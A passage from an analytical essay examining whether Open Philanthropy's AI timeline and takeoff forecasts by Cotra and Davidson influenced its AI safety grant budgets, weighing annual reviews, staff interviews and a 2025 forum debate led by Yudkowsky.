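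These figures also make it less certain that technical grants fell after the takeoff report. Barnes found a 30% fall in 2023, but the staff's figures show none. The two counts must cover different grants, since Barnes's total for 2022 is more than twice Cotra's. Cotra may have left out technical work that other teams funded. If her count is the better guide, spending after January 2023 is weaker evidence against the takeoff report's influence than Barnes's count suggests.

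A staff shortage would hide a forecast's effect on spending, but leaders worried by the forecast could have tried to end the shortage. Open Philanthropy nearly doubled its staff in 2022. In September 2023, almost two years after Davidson had his basic model, Open Philanthropy (2023) said that it had hired over 30 more people that year and was now recruiting for all of its catastrophic-risk teams. If Davidson's draft had convinced leaders that technical research urgently needed more money, they would have had good reason to rebuild the technical team early. But technical grantmakers were hard to hire, so the delay is only modest evidence that the draft had not persuaded them.

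By 2026, a typical Coefficient Giving grant needed active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker investigating it, and staff had cut other steps that caused delays. They approved the first $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematics institute 12 days after their first conversation about it. Grants also grew larger, which let the same number of people commit much more money. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. Cotra had recommended about $25 million in grants by October 2023, whereas a new AI grantmaker in 2026 was likely to direct over $30 million in the first year, and perhaps over $100 million.

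These reforms could have multiplied spending without anyone changing their mind about AI, so their effect could be mistaken for a delayed effect of the reports. But the reforms were not independent of forecasts. The head of AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking gave shorter timelines as one reason to move faster, and cited recent progress, AI systems that write software, AI companies' revenue and personal experience with the technology. All of this evidence is newer than the biological anchors report and Davidson's first takeoff model. Coefficient Giving still says staff time is the main limit on its impact, so even the 2026 total may be lower than its leaders would like.

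### Grants that could separate the causes

Davidson had the basic takeoff argument by December 2021, and in every period since then something else was also pushing spending up or down:

| Period | Upward pressure | Downward pressure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 to October 2022 | More safety organisations | Falling assets, competition from FTX, no leader for technical grants |
| November 2022 to January 2023 | Emergency grants | The pause and the higher bar |
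| February 2023 to the end of 2024 | ChatGPT, the gap FTX left, recovering assets | The higher bar, few technical grantmakers |
| 2025 and 2026 | More staff, faster approvals, visible AI progress, expected new donors | Continuing limits on staff time |

The first period offers the best test of the takeoff report, because ChatGPT was not yet out and most other pressures were pushing funding down. Barnes's jump in technical grants in 2022 is therefore stronger evidence of the report's effect than a rise in any later year. But at least some of the smaller grants came from a request for proposals that Beckstead had started before he left in 2021. That request probably came before Davidson's model, and Open Philanthropy might have funded the same projects without it. Better evidence would be grants that staff first considered in 2022 and approved before November, with written reasons that mention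 a short takeoff.

Biosecurity is again a useful comparison, because the donors' losses, the pause, the higher bar and the later reforms affected it as well as AI safety. FTX's collapse also affected both. By June 2022, the Future Fund had given about $30 million to biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes, more than it had given to AI. Only a cause specific to AI, such as a forecast or ChatGPT, would make AI grants grow much faster than biosecurity grants.

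In 2026, funding for biosecurity and AI safety grew at similar enough rates that shared causes could explain most of the growth in both. A similar comparison for 2021–2023 would be better evidence of the reports' effect on spending, but it would require counting AI and biosecurity grants by the same rules every year.

AI governance grants could show whether the shortage of technical grantmakers was hiding an effect of the reports. In 2023, the governance team had five people, while Cotra was handling technical grants almost alone. If the takeoff report had made leaders want to spend more on AI in general, governance grants should have risen first, because that team had more time to approve them. If governance grants also stayed flat, the shortage would be a poor explanation for the lack of a clear response.

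## What has the funder said about how its forecasts were used?

Before a forecast can change a grant, leaders have to believe it and set a budget accordingly, and grantmakers then have to choose different projects. Open Philanthropy's leaders and staff have described each of these steps in annual reviews, blog posts and interviews, but they said a lot about why they wanted the forecasts and very little about how they used them.

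### What the annual reviews tied to budgets

In the 2019 review, before he had results from the AI research, Karnofsky said he wanted it to help settle what share of Open Philanthropy's available money would go to long-termist causes. He repeated an earlier statement that the share was reasonably likely to be more than half. The goal for the AI research was to finish the reports. He set a target date for a spending model only on the near-termist side, where he hoped Berger's new team would have a working version within a year.

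In the review of 2020, Karnofsky explained that Peter Favaloro and Saarthak Gupta had estimated how much the near-termist team should spend each year and how much it should save. Their model took account of how quickly good grants run out within a year, how opportunities decline as the world improves, how fast other donors increase their giving, and what return the savings earn. Karnofsky wrote that it "informed our decision to allocate $100 million to GiveWell top charities". He added that the team also allowed for GiveWell's expectation of finding better opportunities in later years and its preference for gradual growth in its funding.

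Karnofsky described no similar link between research and a budget for AI. He listed the reports by Cotra and Davidson as finished and relevant to future priorities. He then gave the research team the new task of examining what risks transformative AI might pose and what those risks meant for "today's priorities". So after two forecasts, the team still had to work out what Open Philanthropy should do differently.

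Total giving then grew quickly, but mostly in global health. Karnofsky and Berger reported in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that Open Philanthropy recommended over $400 million in 2021, up from over $200 million the year before. Its support for GiveWell's recommendations rose from $100 million to $300 million, which accounts for roughly the whole increase. Cotra had begun her timelines research partly to help decide which causes would get most of the organisation's planned growth, but the first large expansion after she published went mostly to causes her forecast was not about.

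This doesn't show that the leaders rejected her forecast, since Open Philanthropy had many health charities ready to use more money and few such organisations in AI safety. But in the same review, Karnofsky and Berger explained other budget decisions and sometimes credited research. For example, staff had re-estimated the value of an extra home in expensive American cities and concluded that grants for housing reform had room to expand. Davidson's growth report appears in a list of publications, with no comment on what it meant for spending.

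A year later, Berger's review of 2022 likewise listed the takeoff report among recent research, alongside work on schooling in Indonesia and electricity shortages in Africa. Yet the same review announced a major budget decision: in the autumn of 2022, the leaders had decided to reconsider how they divided Open Philanthropy's money between causes. Through 2022, about 70% had gone to global health and wellbeing and only 30% to long-termist causes. The long-termist share was well short of the majority that Karnofsky had thought likely, mainly because good long-termist grants were scarce.

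They made that decision when Davidson's report was nearly final and Cotra had just brought her median forecast forward to 2040, so the timing is consistent with the forecasts having influenced it. But Berger gave two other reasons: the growth of the long-termist fields and the donors' losses, which had made the trade-off between causes more direct.

By March 2024, the leaders had decided to keep the higher funding bar while "aiming to roughly double" spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years, if they could find good enough grants, according to a passage from the review of 2023 quoted by the forum commenter Cirstea. Cirstea thought this might be "wildly conservative", given how much AI timelines had shortened. He roughly estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent at most $150 million on AI risk in the past year, so doubling would bring it to at most $300 million.

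Berger presented the new priorities as a response to the upheavals of the previous two years, including the fall in assets and the loss of the FTX Future Fund. He also noted that Open Philanthropy only recommends grants. Tuna and Moskovitz own the money, and he wrote that they would now have a say in some decisions that staff had recently made alone. Even a full account of how the reports affected staff would therefore not cover Tuna and Moskovitz, who could overrule the staff.

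A year later, Berger explained a "major change in our direction" by saying that Good Ventures was nearing the rate of spending its founders wanted. Again, this reason did not involve an AI forecast.

### How much to read into the silence

In these reviews, the leaders never attributed an AI budget to any of the four reports. One possible reason is that staff could not find enough good AI grants, so the budget did not limit spending and the leaders had no need to explain its size. Another is that the reports confirmed an existing plan, since people seldom announce that they are keeping one.

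Open Philanthropy also became less open over the same years. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that it originally intended to publish its reasons for turning down grants, and that it once published a frank assessment of its first two programme officers' strengths and weaknesses. It gave up both practices. Once AI policy became contentious in 2023, it had more to lose from candour because so many projects depended on its money. Her interviewer said some opponents were by then searching its publications for anything embarrassing. If a leader had moved $50 million because of an in-house forecast, they would have had good reason not to publicise it.

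This excuse is more plausible for the later reviews than for the earlier ones. In 2020 and 2021, Karnofsky was willing to say which model had informed a $100 million decision, and he had told readers to expect the AI research to affect budgets too. He reported no such effect in those years, which is modest evidence that the research had not yet changed a budget.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy ran a contest for essays that would influence its views on AI risk. Berger and Oehlsen recalled that the top prize went to the Forecasting Research Institute for a paper that strongly challenged the organisation's thinking. They gave the prize as an example of supporting people who disagree with them, and did not mention any grant that the paper changed.

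### What Karnofsky believed before and after

The reports could have changed Karnofsky's beliefs even if he never mentioned them in connection with a budget. In 2021 he published his own forecast on Cold Takes, with both timeline reports available to him:

| Forecast | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2016 | At least 10% | – | – |
| Cotra, 2020 | 12–15% | 47% by 2050 | 78% |
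| Davidson's first report, 2021 | 8% | – | 20% |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | More than 10% | 50% by 2060 | About two-thirds |

In 2016, he had based the high priority of AI on the figure for 2036. Two reports and about two years of work gave him better grounds for that figure but did not change it.

His figures for later dates are more likely to be based partly on the research. His estimate of two-thirds by 2100 lies between Cotra's forecast and Davidson's, much closer to Cotra's. Giving four-fifths of the weight to Cotra's forecast and one-fifth to Davidson's produces 66% by 2100 and 11–14% by 2036, which matches both of Karnofsky's figures. He didn't publish any weights, and he could also have drawn on surveys and his own judgement, but a heavy weight on Cotra's forecast would fit his earlier description of it as the most informative one available.

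Karnofsky's forecasts for years after 2036 could have affected the budget even though his forecast for 2036 stayed at 10%. In 2016 he had argued from the chance of transformative AI *within 20 years*, and by 2021 a 20-year window ran to 2041. A straight line between his figures for 2036 and 2060 gives a chance of about 18% by 2041. In the earlier worked example, moving from 10% to 18% raised the best budget by 38%. If he still applied his 2016 reasoning, Karnofsky therefore had grounds for wanting a larger programme in 2021, although he and Berger did not make that argument in their review of the year.

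His published figures are poor evidence of whether he changed his mind, because he gave the most important one as a minimum both times. He could have privately moved from 12% to 20%, or from 25% to 15% as Cotra did, and still have written "more than 10%".

Karnofsky's public use of the reports is much clearer. He and Berger wrote that his *Most Important Century* series on Cold Takes turned much of Open Philanthropy's research into an argument that this might be the most important century for humanity. The New York Times journalist Ezra Klein interviewed him about it. By then Karnofsky also ran the long-termist half of the organisation's grantmaking, after Berger became co-chief executive in June 2021 and took over the rest. He was therefore deciding how much to spend on AI while using the reports to persuade other people that it mattered. That fits the justification explanation, but the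 reports could still have influenced his spending, since people also argue for conclusions that research has led them to.

### Research on one side, grants on the other

Cotra is the best source on how the forecasts related to the grants, because she worked on both. She joined Open Philanthropy in 2016 but did not lead on a grant until FTX collapsed in late 2022. In an interview recorded in 2025, she told 80,000 Hours that it was odd to have gone six years without doing so at an organisation whose "core product" was giving money away.

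Cotra was one of the few people outside the technical safety team who thought much about technical safety, but the way the team chose grants had put her off joining it. She said that between 2015 and 2022, the team based most decisions on whether the applicant was an impressive researcher who cared about AI safety. The recipients were often academics, and many studied interpretability, which aims to explain what goes on inside AI systems, or adversarial robustness, which aims to make systems hard to trick. Cotra thought these were reasonable bets, but nobody had worked out in detail how each line of research would produce a technique that could help prevent AI from taking over.

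A forecast has little effect on choices made in this way. Suppose one researcher has a project that should produce results in three years, and a stronger researcher has one that should take 15. A funder who expects transformative AI in 2055 can wait for the slower project, while one who expects it within ten years should prefer the faster one. But if staff choose the stronger researcher, they will fund the slower project whichever date they believe.

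This could explain why the mix of spending changed so little in response to the first reports, though the total amount could still have changed. It also fits the recollection of the forum commenter who doubted that the takeoff report had much effect on technical grants.

Cotra acknowledged that the old approach had a sensible rationale. Staff might need months to form their own view of a research field, and they would give away less money in the meantime. Afterwards they would probably still be uncertain and want to diversify their grants, so they might as well rely on advisers and diversify from the start.

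Cotra described her own research as similarly detached from the rest of the organisation. The demand for it came from Karnofsky, who wanted to work out timelines, takeoff speeds and how AI might take over the world, and to have answers ready for the strongest objections. Cotra thought that under different leaders, Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside institute to do such work. Karnofsky discussed her findings with her at length, but he acted like the head of a university laboratory where each researcher has their own project, and her work was "not integrated into a whole".

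By contrast, when Cotra spent 2025 advising Emily Oehlsen, who had taken over the work on catastrophic risks, she knew that Oehlsen needed her answers and would act on them. Cotra called this "very novel for me as a way to work".

Her testimony counts against a strong version of the influence explanation, because authors usually have a motive to exaggerate how much their work mattered and she did the opposite. It isn't conclusive. She was explaining, several years after the events, why she had felt lonely in her job, and the interviewer did not ask about the size of the AI budget. She said that nobody had shown her where her answers fitted, but Karnofsky could have used her conclusions in decisions that she did not see.

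The research also lost its patron, Karnofsky, early. He went on leave in March 2023, about six weeks after Davidson published the takeoff report, and left for good in April 2024. According to the announcement that Berger quotes, Karnofsky had been discussing with Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz since 2018 how Open Philanthropy could run without him. Cotra's timelines project began around the time those discussions did.

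Cotra said that after Karnofsky stepped back, leaders' demand for this kind of research "evaporated a little bit". The report that forecast the earliest dates was therefore published just as the leader most interested in such reports was leaving, although he could have learned its argument from drafts more than a year before.

### A forecaster becomes a grantmaker

Cotra gained control over some of the money in late 2023, when she took on the technical safety programme, which had lost its earlier staff. She argued in a long memo that staff should develop their own views about which research directions mattered and why. She hoped leaders would debate this with her and the organisation would settle on a shared position. The leaders were somewhat sceptical but let her try this approach. She later said that Open Philanthropy was investing money in her but not much attention.

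She compromised by relying mostly on the old judgements about the researcher for renewals and for people who already knew Open Philanthropy, and, for a few larger bets, trying to write down exactly why the work was worth funding.

The second approach led to Cotra's request for proposals for AI agent benchmarks, which Open Philanthropy published in November 2023. She called it by far the narrowest and most thoroughly justified technical request the organisation had issued. It listed the properties of a good benchmark and gave examples of better and worse ones. Above all, it pushed applicants towards harder and more realistic tasks, and Cotra said that those who thought their tasks were hard enough were probably wrong.

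The resulting grants totaled $25 million, about as much as Cotra had recommended for all technical safety work in her first year as a grantmaker. Of everything the funder has said, this is the strongest evidence that the forecasts affected which kinds of safety work it funded. Cotra had spent years asking how anyone could tell that transformative AI was close, and once she had a budget, she paid other people to collect evidence on that question. A grantmaker who judged applicants mainly by their research records might have funded some of the same benchmarks, but probably would not have put so much money into one type of project.

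The effect came more from Cotra's interests and working methods than from her report's conclusions. Her median forecast of about 2055, which she had already abandoned, would have been a poor reason to fund an early warning in 2023. The effect also depended on luck. She credits the collapse of FTX with pushing her into grantmaking, and she might otherwise have kept writing reports.

Her approach did not take over the programme either. She was happy with the benchmark grants, but said her wider attempt to base grants on a detailed understanding of the research was "not a wild success". She struggled to hire people who shared an idea she had not fully worked out herself, and in September 2024 she took four months off.

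Cotra could have influenced the later growth in spending as an adviser. She returned because Open Philanthropy was about to appoint a new head of its work on catastrophic risks, who she thought would need help. In 2025, before moving to METR, she helped Oehlsen examine what the organisation had funded, the results, what it expected from AI and how those expectations informed its strategy. By the time of the interview, Cotra thought that AI would probably outperform the best human experts at every kind of remote work in the early 2030s, roughly 20 years before the median in her report. If she persuaded Oehlsen to spend faster, she did so using a very different forecast from the one in her report.

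### The reasons given for the increase in 2025 and 2026

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving published Oehlsen's explanation of why it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety that year. She linked timelines to spending more plainly than any of the annual reviews had. Many experts now expected transformative AI sooner, she wrote, possibly within a few years. So did she, largely because of recent evidence such as AI agents that write software, AI companies' revenue and her own use of the technology. Her other main reason for speeding up spending was the prospect of new donors.

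Coefficient Giving also changed some of its work because of shorter timelines. In 2025 Claire Zabel set up a team to plan for transformative AI possibly arriving within the next few years. The other AI teams each cover a subject, such as technical research or policy, and plan for a range of arrival dates. Beliefs about timing therefore affected the mix of work as well as its pace, at least in how the organisation used its staff.

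Oehlsen added that she was uncertain about these projections, and that most of the work would be worth doing even if AI took much longer. The two statements are compatible because, as in the earlier worked example, a grant can clear the funding bar at almost any plausible probability while a higher probability still justifies a larger budget. On her account, forecasts affect how urgently and generously Coefficient Giving funds AI safety much more than they affect whether it funds the field at all.

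She did not mention any of the four reports. When she thanked colleagues for their foresight, she named Zabel, Muehlhauser and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who all run grant programmes. This omission proves little, because Coefficient Giving was using the post to recruit staff and attract founders of ambitious new organisations. Those readers would find recent evidence more persuasive than a 2020 forecast whose assumed growth rates had turned out to be too low.

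The March 2024 plan is better evidence, because the leaders made it before they knew how much they would end up spending. They already had all four reports and, after weighing everything they knew, aimed to double spending on catastrophic risks over several years. According to Coefficient Giving's later totals, funding for AI safety and biosecurity together more than doubled in one year, from about $198 million in 2024 to $416 million in 2025. The 2026 total was on track to reach at least $1.15 billion, nearly six times the 2024 figure.

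The leaders may have counted a slightly different set of grants when they made the plan, and the plan depended on finding good opportunities. But most of the increase was beyond what they had planned when the reports were their newest in-house forecasts. The unplanned part must be due to something they learned or gained after March 2024, and all of Oehlsen's reasons fit that description.

The reports could still have shaped how Oehlsen and her colleagues interpreted the new evidence. She had worked at Open Philanthropy since the time it was publishing the timeline reports, and people often forget where they first encountered an idea. In their 2025 essay, Berger and Oehlsen took their median date for artificial general intelligence, June 2033, from the public forecasting site Metaculus, not from Cotra or Davidson. They listed forecasts of timelines and takeoff speeds among the work they valued,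 as a way to help society see what is coming.

But they also wrote that AI might soon automate software engineering, and that early modelling suggested this could start a feedback loop that greatly sped up further progress. They did not say whose modelling they meant. The same loop was central to Davidson's takeoff report, and a leader who already accepted his argument would have had more reason for alarm when AI systems began writing much of the world's code.

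## Did the forecasts' long timelines hold funding back?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI co-founder who had attacked Cotra's method in 2021, thinks the forecasts greatly affected Open Philanthropy's funding, for the worse. On 20 December 2025 he published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* and asked insiders to prove him wrong. He believed that until ChatGPT came out, two opinions controlled the organisation's funding and public reputation: that artificial general intelligence was about 30 years away, a figure he took from Cotra's report, and that the chance of "utter AI ruin" was at most 10%. His example of the second was a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%.

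If Yudkowsky is right, the reports did influence Open Philanthropy, but they made it do less than it should have. He relied mainly on his memory of Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra and Carlsmith represented the organisation's view, and that MIRI should expect staff to judge its funding on roughly those premises. He also called himself an outsider who had not followed Open Philanthropy closely.

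### MIRI's grants

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to MIRI, a small nonprofit that had warned about advanced AI since before Open Philanthropy existed. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* recalled from the grant write-up that staff could have given anywhere from $0.5 million to $1.5 million and chose the lowest figure because of the signal it would send. The commenter had also heard a rumour that staff did this because academics they interviewed about funding AI research had dismissed MIRI as cranks, and staff worried that associating with it would damage their own credibility.

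A funder with that worry would have kept MIRI's grant small no matter when it expected transformative AI to arrive. The grant also came about four years before Cotra published her report. Later grants were larger, including $3.75 million over three years in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. Open Philanthropy made the 2020 grant in February, while Cotra was still working on her report, so the growth in MIRI's funding is weak evidence of how her long timeline affected that funding. MIRI might have received more from a funder that shared its forecasts.

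### What would have changed his mind

Yudkowsky asked for evidence that people who expected AI sooner, or thought ruin more likely, had real power over substantial funding before ChatGPT was released. He would also have accepted evidence that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. He did not care whether staff could disagree in meetings or on forums, since he expected any organisation to allow that.

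He also would not give credit for statements such as Karnofsky's estimate of a 10% chance by 2036. He compared them to an announcement by a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship. While somebody is shouting for everyone to get to the lifeboats, the passenger says that his own analysis gives a 10% chance of the ship sinking within a week. People who trust the passenger will stay where they are, even though his number sounds like a warning.

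The analogy is weak because most people in 2016 did not think the ship was in danger at all. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* reports that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant roughly 10 to 20 years, and people with long timelines saw no sign that general intelligence would arrive within 30. By that standard, Karnofsky was planning for short timelines, while Cotra's median was near the long end. Much of the later debate was about whether Karnofsky's timelines or Cotra's had guided the grants.

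### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky, who by then worked at the AI company Anthropic, confirmed that the forecast he published in 2021 fairly described what he had believed for several years. He said he could sympathise with someone who had put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 40–50%, but not with someone who had put it below 10%. In 2025 he put the chance above 50% by about 2031. He acknowledged that his earlier timelines might have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was.

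Karnofsky disagreed that bad timelines would show he had made bad decisions. He compared himself to a trader deciding whether to buy a stock and how to limit the losses if the price falls. The trader does not need an accurate probability for every future price, and working those out would take time away from the decision. Karnofsky said that between 2016 and 2022 he spent significant time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if it had ten years, five years or three, and whether it was already doing the most important of those things.

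He also thought that following the people with the shortest timelines would often have led to worse choices. Many of them wanted more money for alignment research and less effort on policy, and some measured success by how much money the organisation gave out. He did not wish Open Philanthropy had done more of this, "even if I assume we're currently 1 year (or whatever) from AGI".

That remark suggests that an earlier forecast would not have led Karnofsky to spend much faster. So does his statement that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had felt like "plenty to motivate urgent action". If he thought any chance in that range called for the same urgency, then neither Cotra's 12–15% nor the takeoff model's 30% gave him a new reason to act. But he was describing how urgent the problem felt, and he did not say that he would have set the same budget at 10% as at 50%. In the earlier worked example, a dollar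 spent on AI safety is almost three times as valuable at 50% as at 10%.

He planned for three- and five-year cases but didn't name a grant that came out of that planning, which makes it a weaker answer to Yudkowsky. We can't tell whether the planning redirected money or reassured him that existing grants were good enough.

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover "under 10% or over 90%". Another commenter quoted this line in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, and Karnofsky indicated in his reply that he had held this view for most of the period. He had overseen the AI work, so at least one person with power over the money rejected the low estimate of ruin that Yudkowsky thought was guiding funding. Yudkowsky answered that a range like that was still no help to someone organising the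 lifeboats. That objection is about how Karnofsky spoke to the public, and it doesn't support the claim that everyone who controlled funding thought ruin was at most 10% likely.

### Acting on the early scenarios

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety lab Redwood Research, said Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong number. He thought Open Philanthropy aimed most of its AI safety money at scenarios in which AI arrived within 30 years and the risk was above 10%. Many staff thought those scenarios were likely. Many also thought they could do more good in them, which would have been a reason to focus on them even for someone who expected AI in the 2050s.

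The same worked example, in which a dollar does 10 units of good if AI arrives by 2036 and 1 unit if it arrives later, shows how this can happen. With a 15% chance of early arrival, the early case contributes 1.5 units of expected value and the late case 0.85, so the early case accounts for 64% of the dollar's expected value even though it is unlikely. At Karnofsky's 10%, it still accounts for just over half. A grantmaker who accepted Cotra's forecast would therefore focus much of their attention on AI arriving decades before her median date.

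Shlegeris thought staff would have made very different grants if they had simply done whatever was best assuming that AI was more than 30 years off and the risk was below 10%. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the chance of AI within 20 years was important to how highly Karnofsky prioritized the cause. Shlegeris acknowledged that he had backed up only some of his claims and had given no evidence for the part about risk.

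His claim that *most* of the money was given with short timelines in mind is hard to reconcile with the reasons Open Philanthropy published. Its case for the OpenAI grant depended partly on AI arriving within 20 years. But CSET received about $102 million, almost half of the money committed from 2015 to 2021, and the case for its founding grant gave no date for AI's arrival. Berger and Oehlsen describe the early strategy as support for academic research, new institutions and training for people who might work on the problem. Such projects often take a decade or more to pay off, so a funder that expected AI in the 2050s might well have chosen them too. They also suit a funder that doesn't know what else to fund, which is roughly how Berger and Oehlsen remember the situation.

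Rohin Shah, who defended the biological anchors in the same discussion, reached a similar conclusion but conceded more to Yudkowsky. Shah had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Open Philanthropy funded. He agreed that if one had to ascribe beliefs to the organisation around 2020, they would be a median timeline of about 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin, and said he had some non-public knowledge of this. But he doubted that these beliefs had much effect on grants for technical research, because people almost always prefer to prepare for the scenarios that are easier to influence.

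There is also evidence that people around Open Philanthropy did not all expect long timelines. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that in 2017 he had asked well-known staff there to plot their forecasts without seeing one another's. Their eight median dates for general intelligence were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered that close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff had timelines of 10 to 20 years at the time. His impression was that people around the organisation generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

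Ord's figures are more reliable than memories because he still had the plots, but they cover only one institute in Oxford, and advisers don't approve grants. MacAskill's recollection makes it more believable that staff took early scenarios seriously, but it doesn't show which grants they made as a result.

### Telling the funder what it wants to hear

Yudkowsky thought a funder's beliefs could do harm even if it paid for preparations against early AI. He expected papers to do more harm than good if the funder's staff told researchers that AI was probably many years away and probably wouldn't kill everyone, but that they would pay for papers just in case. His reasons were that researchers who take the danger more seriously might never get the grants, and that those who do get them know "implicitly where their bread is buttered". He had no estimate of how much each effect contributed.

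Shah had anticipated this argument. While he was at CHAI, he asked somebody from Open Philanthropy for their view on a question, and the person refused to give it for fear that grantees would adopt the funder's opinions. Shah was frustrated and tried to persuade them that he and his colleagues were too opinionated to copy anyone. He also thought that people who deferred to Open Philanthropy mostly did so because they considered its staff good thinkers, and would have deferred even without the money.

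This grantee's account is in tension with Yudkowsky's. He remembered staff hiding their beliefs so that he would not conform to them, while Yudkowsky remembered staff describing their beliefs so that MIRI could argue from them. Both could be accurate, since different employees may have handled the problem differently. None of Karnofsky, Shlegeris or Shah directly addressed what Yudkowsky said staff had told him.

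Silence about timelines also does little to stop grantees from conforming to the funder's views once the funder has published long reports on the subject. A researcher who wanted to please Open Philanthropy in 2021 could read Cotra's report. Shah accepted that grantees might have conformed anyway. However, Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the organisation funded many people who disagreed about the nature of AI risk and what to do about it, and that it considered this a strength.

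Yudkowsky then offered an example of paid experts going along with a funder. He said superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had given a 1% chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* could not find that number in the tournament Yudkowsky seemed to have in mind, where the forecasters had given a chance of at least 5%.

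The commenter also pointed out that the superforecasters were less impressed by AI than Open Philanthropy was. In 2022 they predicted that the most expensive training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, rising to only $300 million by 2050. Cotra had predicted a $1 billion run by 2025. If the superforecasters had been trying to agree with the funder, they should have given much higher figures.

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the three advisers behind the 2016 estimate, commissioned a set of AI forecasts that Open Philanthropy paid for, and the forecasters badly underestimated progress. So did some AI-focused forecasters he consulted separately as a check. This makes ordinary error a more likely explanation than flattery of Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point and said he should think somewhat worse of superforecasters in general. But he also suggested that the forecasters might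 have guessed which kind of *disagreement* Open Philanthropy would welcome.

### The 2023 essay contest

To support this suggestion, Yudkowsky cited Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest on AI risk. Entrants could write about the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043, or the chance of an existential catastrophe from losing control of it if it arrived by 2070. One winning essay argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. Another estimated a less than 1% chance that an AI would learn to deceive its trainers by default.

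Yudkowsky said that Open Philanthropy had predictably given all the money to people who argued for longer timelines or lower risk, although its own staff later moved the other way. He compared the winners to a critic under Stalin who complains that the country needs two Stalins. Such a critic seems daring but is in no danger, because he asks for more of what the authorities already favour.

Nobody who replied to him disputed which way the winning essays leaned, but one commenter questioned the motive. The commenter argued that one could just as easily tell a story in which a badly run funder wants outsiders to be *more* alarmed than it is, so that its own position looks moderate. The commenter also thought that Open Philanthropy held the contest only because FTX had started one and then collapsed, and had the impression that staff were not excited by the entries.

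Berger and Oehlsen had cited the top prize as an example of rewarding people who challenged them. Yudkowsky's complaint could still be right, since an essay can challenge the judges while pushing them towards a view they find comfortable. To find out whether the judges favoured one side, we would need to compare the winning essays with the losing ones, because the judges had little opportunity to reward a strong argument for earlier AI if hardly anyone submitted one.

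The contest is poor evidence for Yudkowsky's main claim in any case, because he had asked for evidence from before ChatGPT and the contest took place after it. By 2023 Cotra had moved her median to 2040 and Davidson had published an even more alarming model of takeoff. A judge who agreed with either of them would have had to set that opinion aside to reward an essay arguing that investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

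### What the defence gives up

If Shah and Shlegeris are right, Cotra's late date did little to reduce technical grants. Staff preferred projects that would help if AI came early, and would have done so whether the median was 2035 or 2055. But this also means the reports did little to bring about those grants, including the takeoff report, whose earlier dates would have supported what staff were already doing.

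This fits Cotra's own account that the rest of the organisation seldom used the research. Open Philanthropy's defenders may be right, but unlike her, they had something to gain from playing down the forecast. By the end of 2025 her original forecast looked much too late, so it was convenient for Karnofsky to say that his decisions had not depended on getting the date right. Shlegeris's lab depends heavily on Open Philanthropy for funding, and Shah is a former grantee.

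Shah and Shlegeris's argument also addresses only part of Yudkowsky's charge. A preference for early scenarios affects which projects staff choose, but it does not determine how much Open Philanthropy should spend in total. Neither of them said what that total would have been with a shorter median. Karnofsky came closer to addressing total spending when he rejected the idea of pushing more money out. A forecast far below 10% could still have mattered, since he had said in 2016 that it would have led him to give AI a lower priority.

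If long timelines kept Open Philanthropy from funding anything, it was most likely work to alarm the public. Shah said he didn't know whether Open Philanthropy had been unwilling to fund such work, and mostly didn't recall many projects that were ready for money in 2020. A funder that expected AI around 2050 might have seen no hurry to start any, but a funder that feared looking foolish to academics would also have stayed away, whatever its forecast. The reasons staff gave for turning down or discouraging such projects before ChatGPT's release could distinguish between these motives, but Open Philanthropy had by then given up its plan to publish its reasons for rejecting grants.

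## Did the reports influence other funders, researchers and governments?

Evidence that the reports influenced other funders, researchers and governments comes in four grades. A *citation* shows that a writer knew of a report. A *borrowed method* means someone used a report's model or definitions. A *stated change of mind* means someone said a report changed their view. A *changed decision* means someone spent money, wrote a rule or chose a project differently because of a report.

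Evidence that a report had one level of influence doesn't show that it had the next. A researcher can use Cotra's model but reject her forecast date, and a funder can praise a report that supports what it already planned to do.

### The Future Fund's prize

The FTX Future Fund said a better forecast could redirect its money. In September 2022, about two months before it collapsed, it offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed or changed its assumptions about AI. In the announcement, Beckstead, who ran the fund, said he took three possibilities seriously: that worrying about AI was a "misguided sideshow", that the fund should focus on AI even more, and that it was working on the wrong parts of the problem. He wrote that if any of these was right, it "would change how we allocate hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)".

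He published his own probabilities, which were not necessarily his colleagues', and the levels at which the fund would significantly change its thinking:

| Question | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence by January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Artificial general intelligence by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| Human extinction or a drastically worse future through loss of control, if general intelligence arrives by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |

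Beckstead cited all three of the reports Open Philanthropy had published by then. He used the growth report to support the claim that advanced AI could push economic growth well above 10% a year. He called Davidson's estimate of 8% by 2036 the best version of an approach he favoured, and noted that Cotra had reached a conclusion similar to his about how much computation general intelligence might need. He also named her report among five past works that would have won $200,000 as the standard reference on one of his questions.

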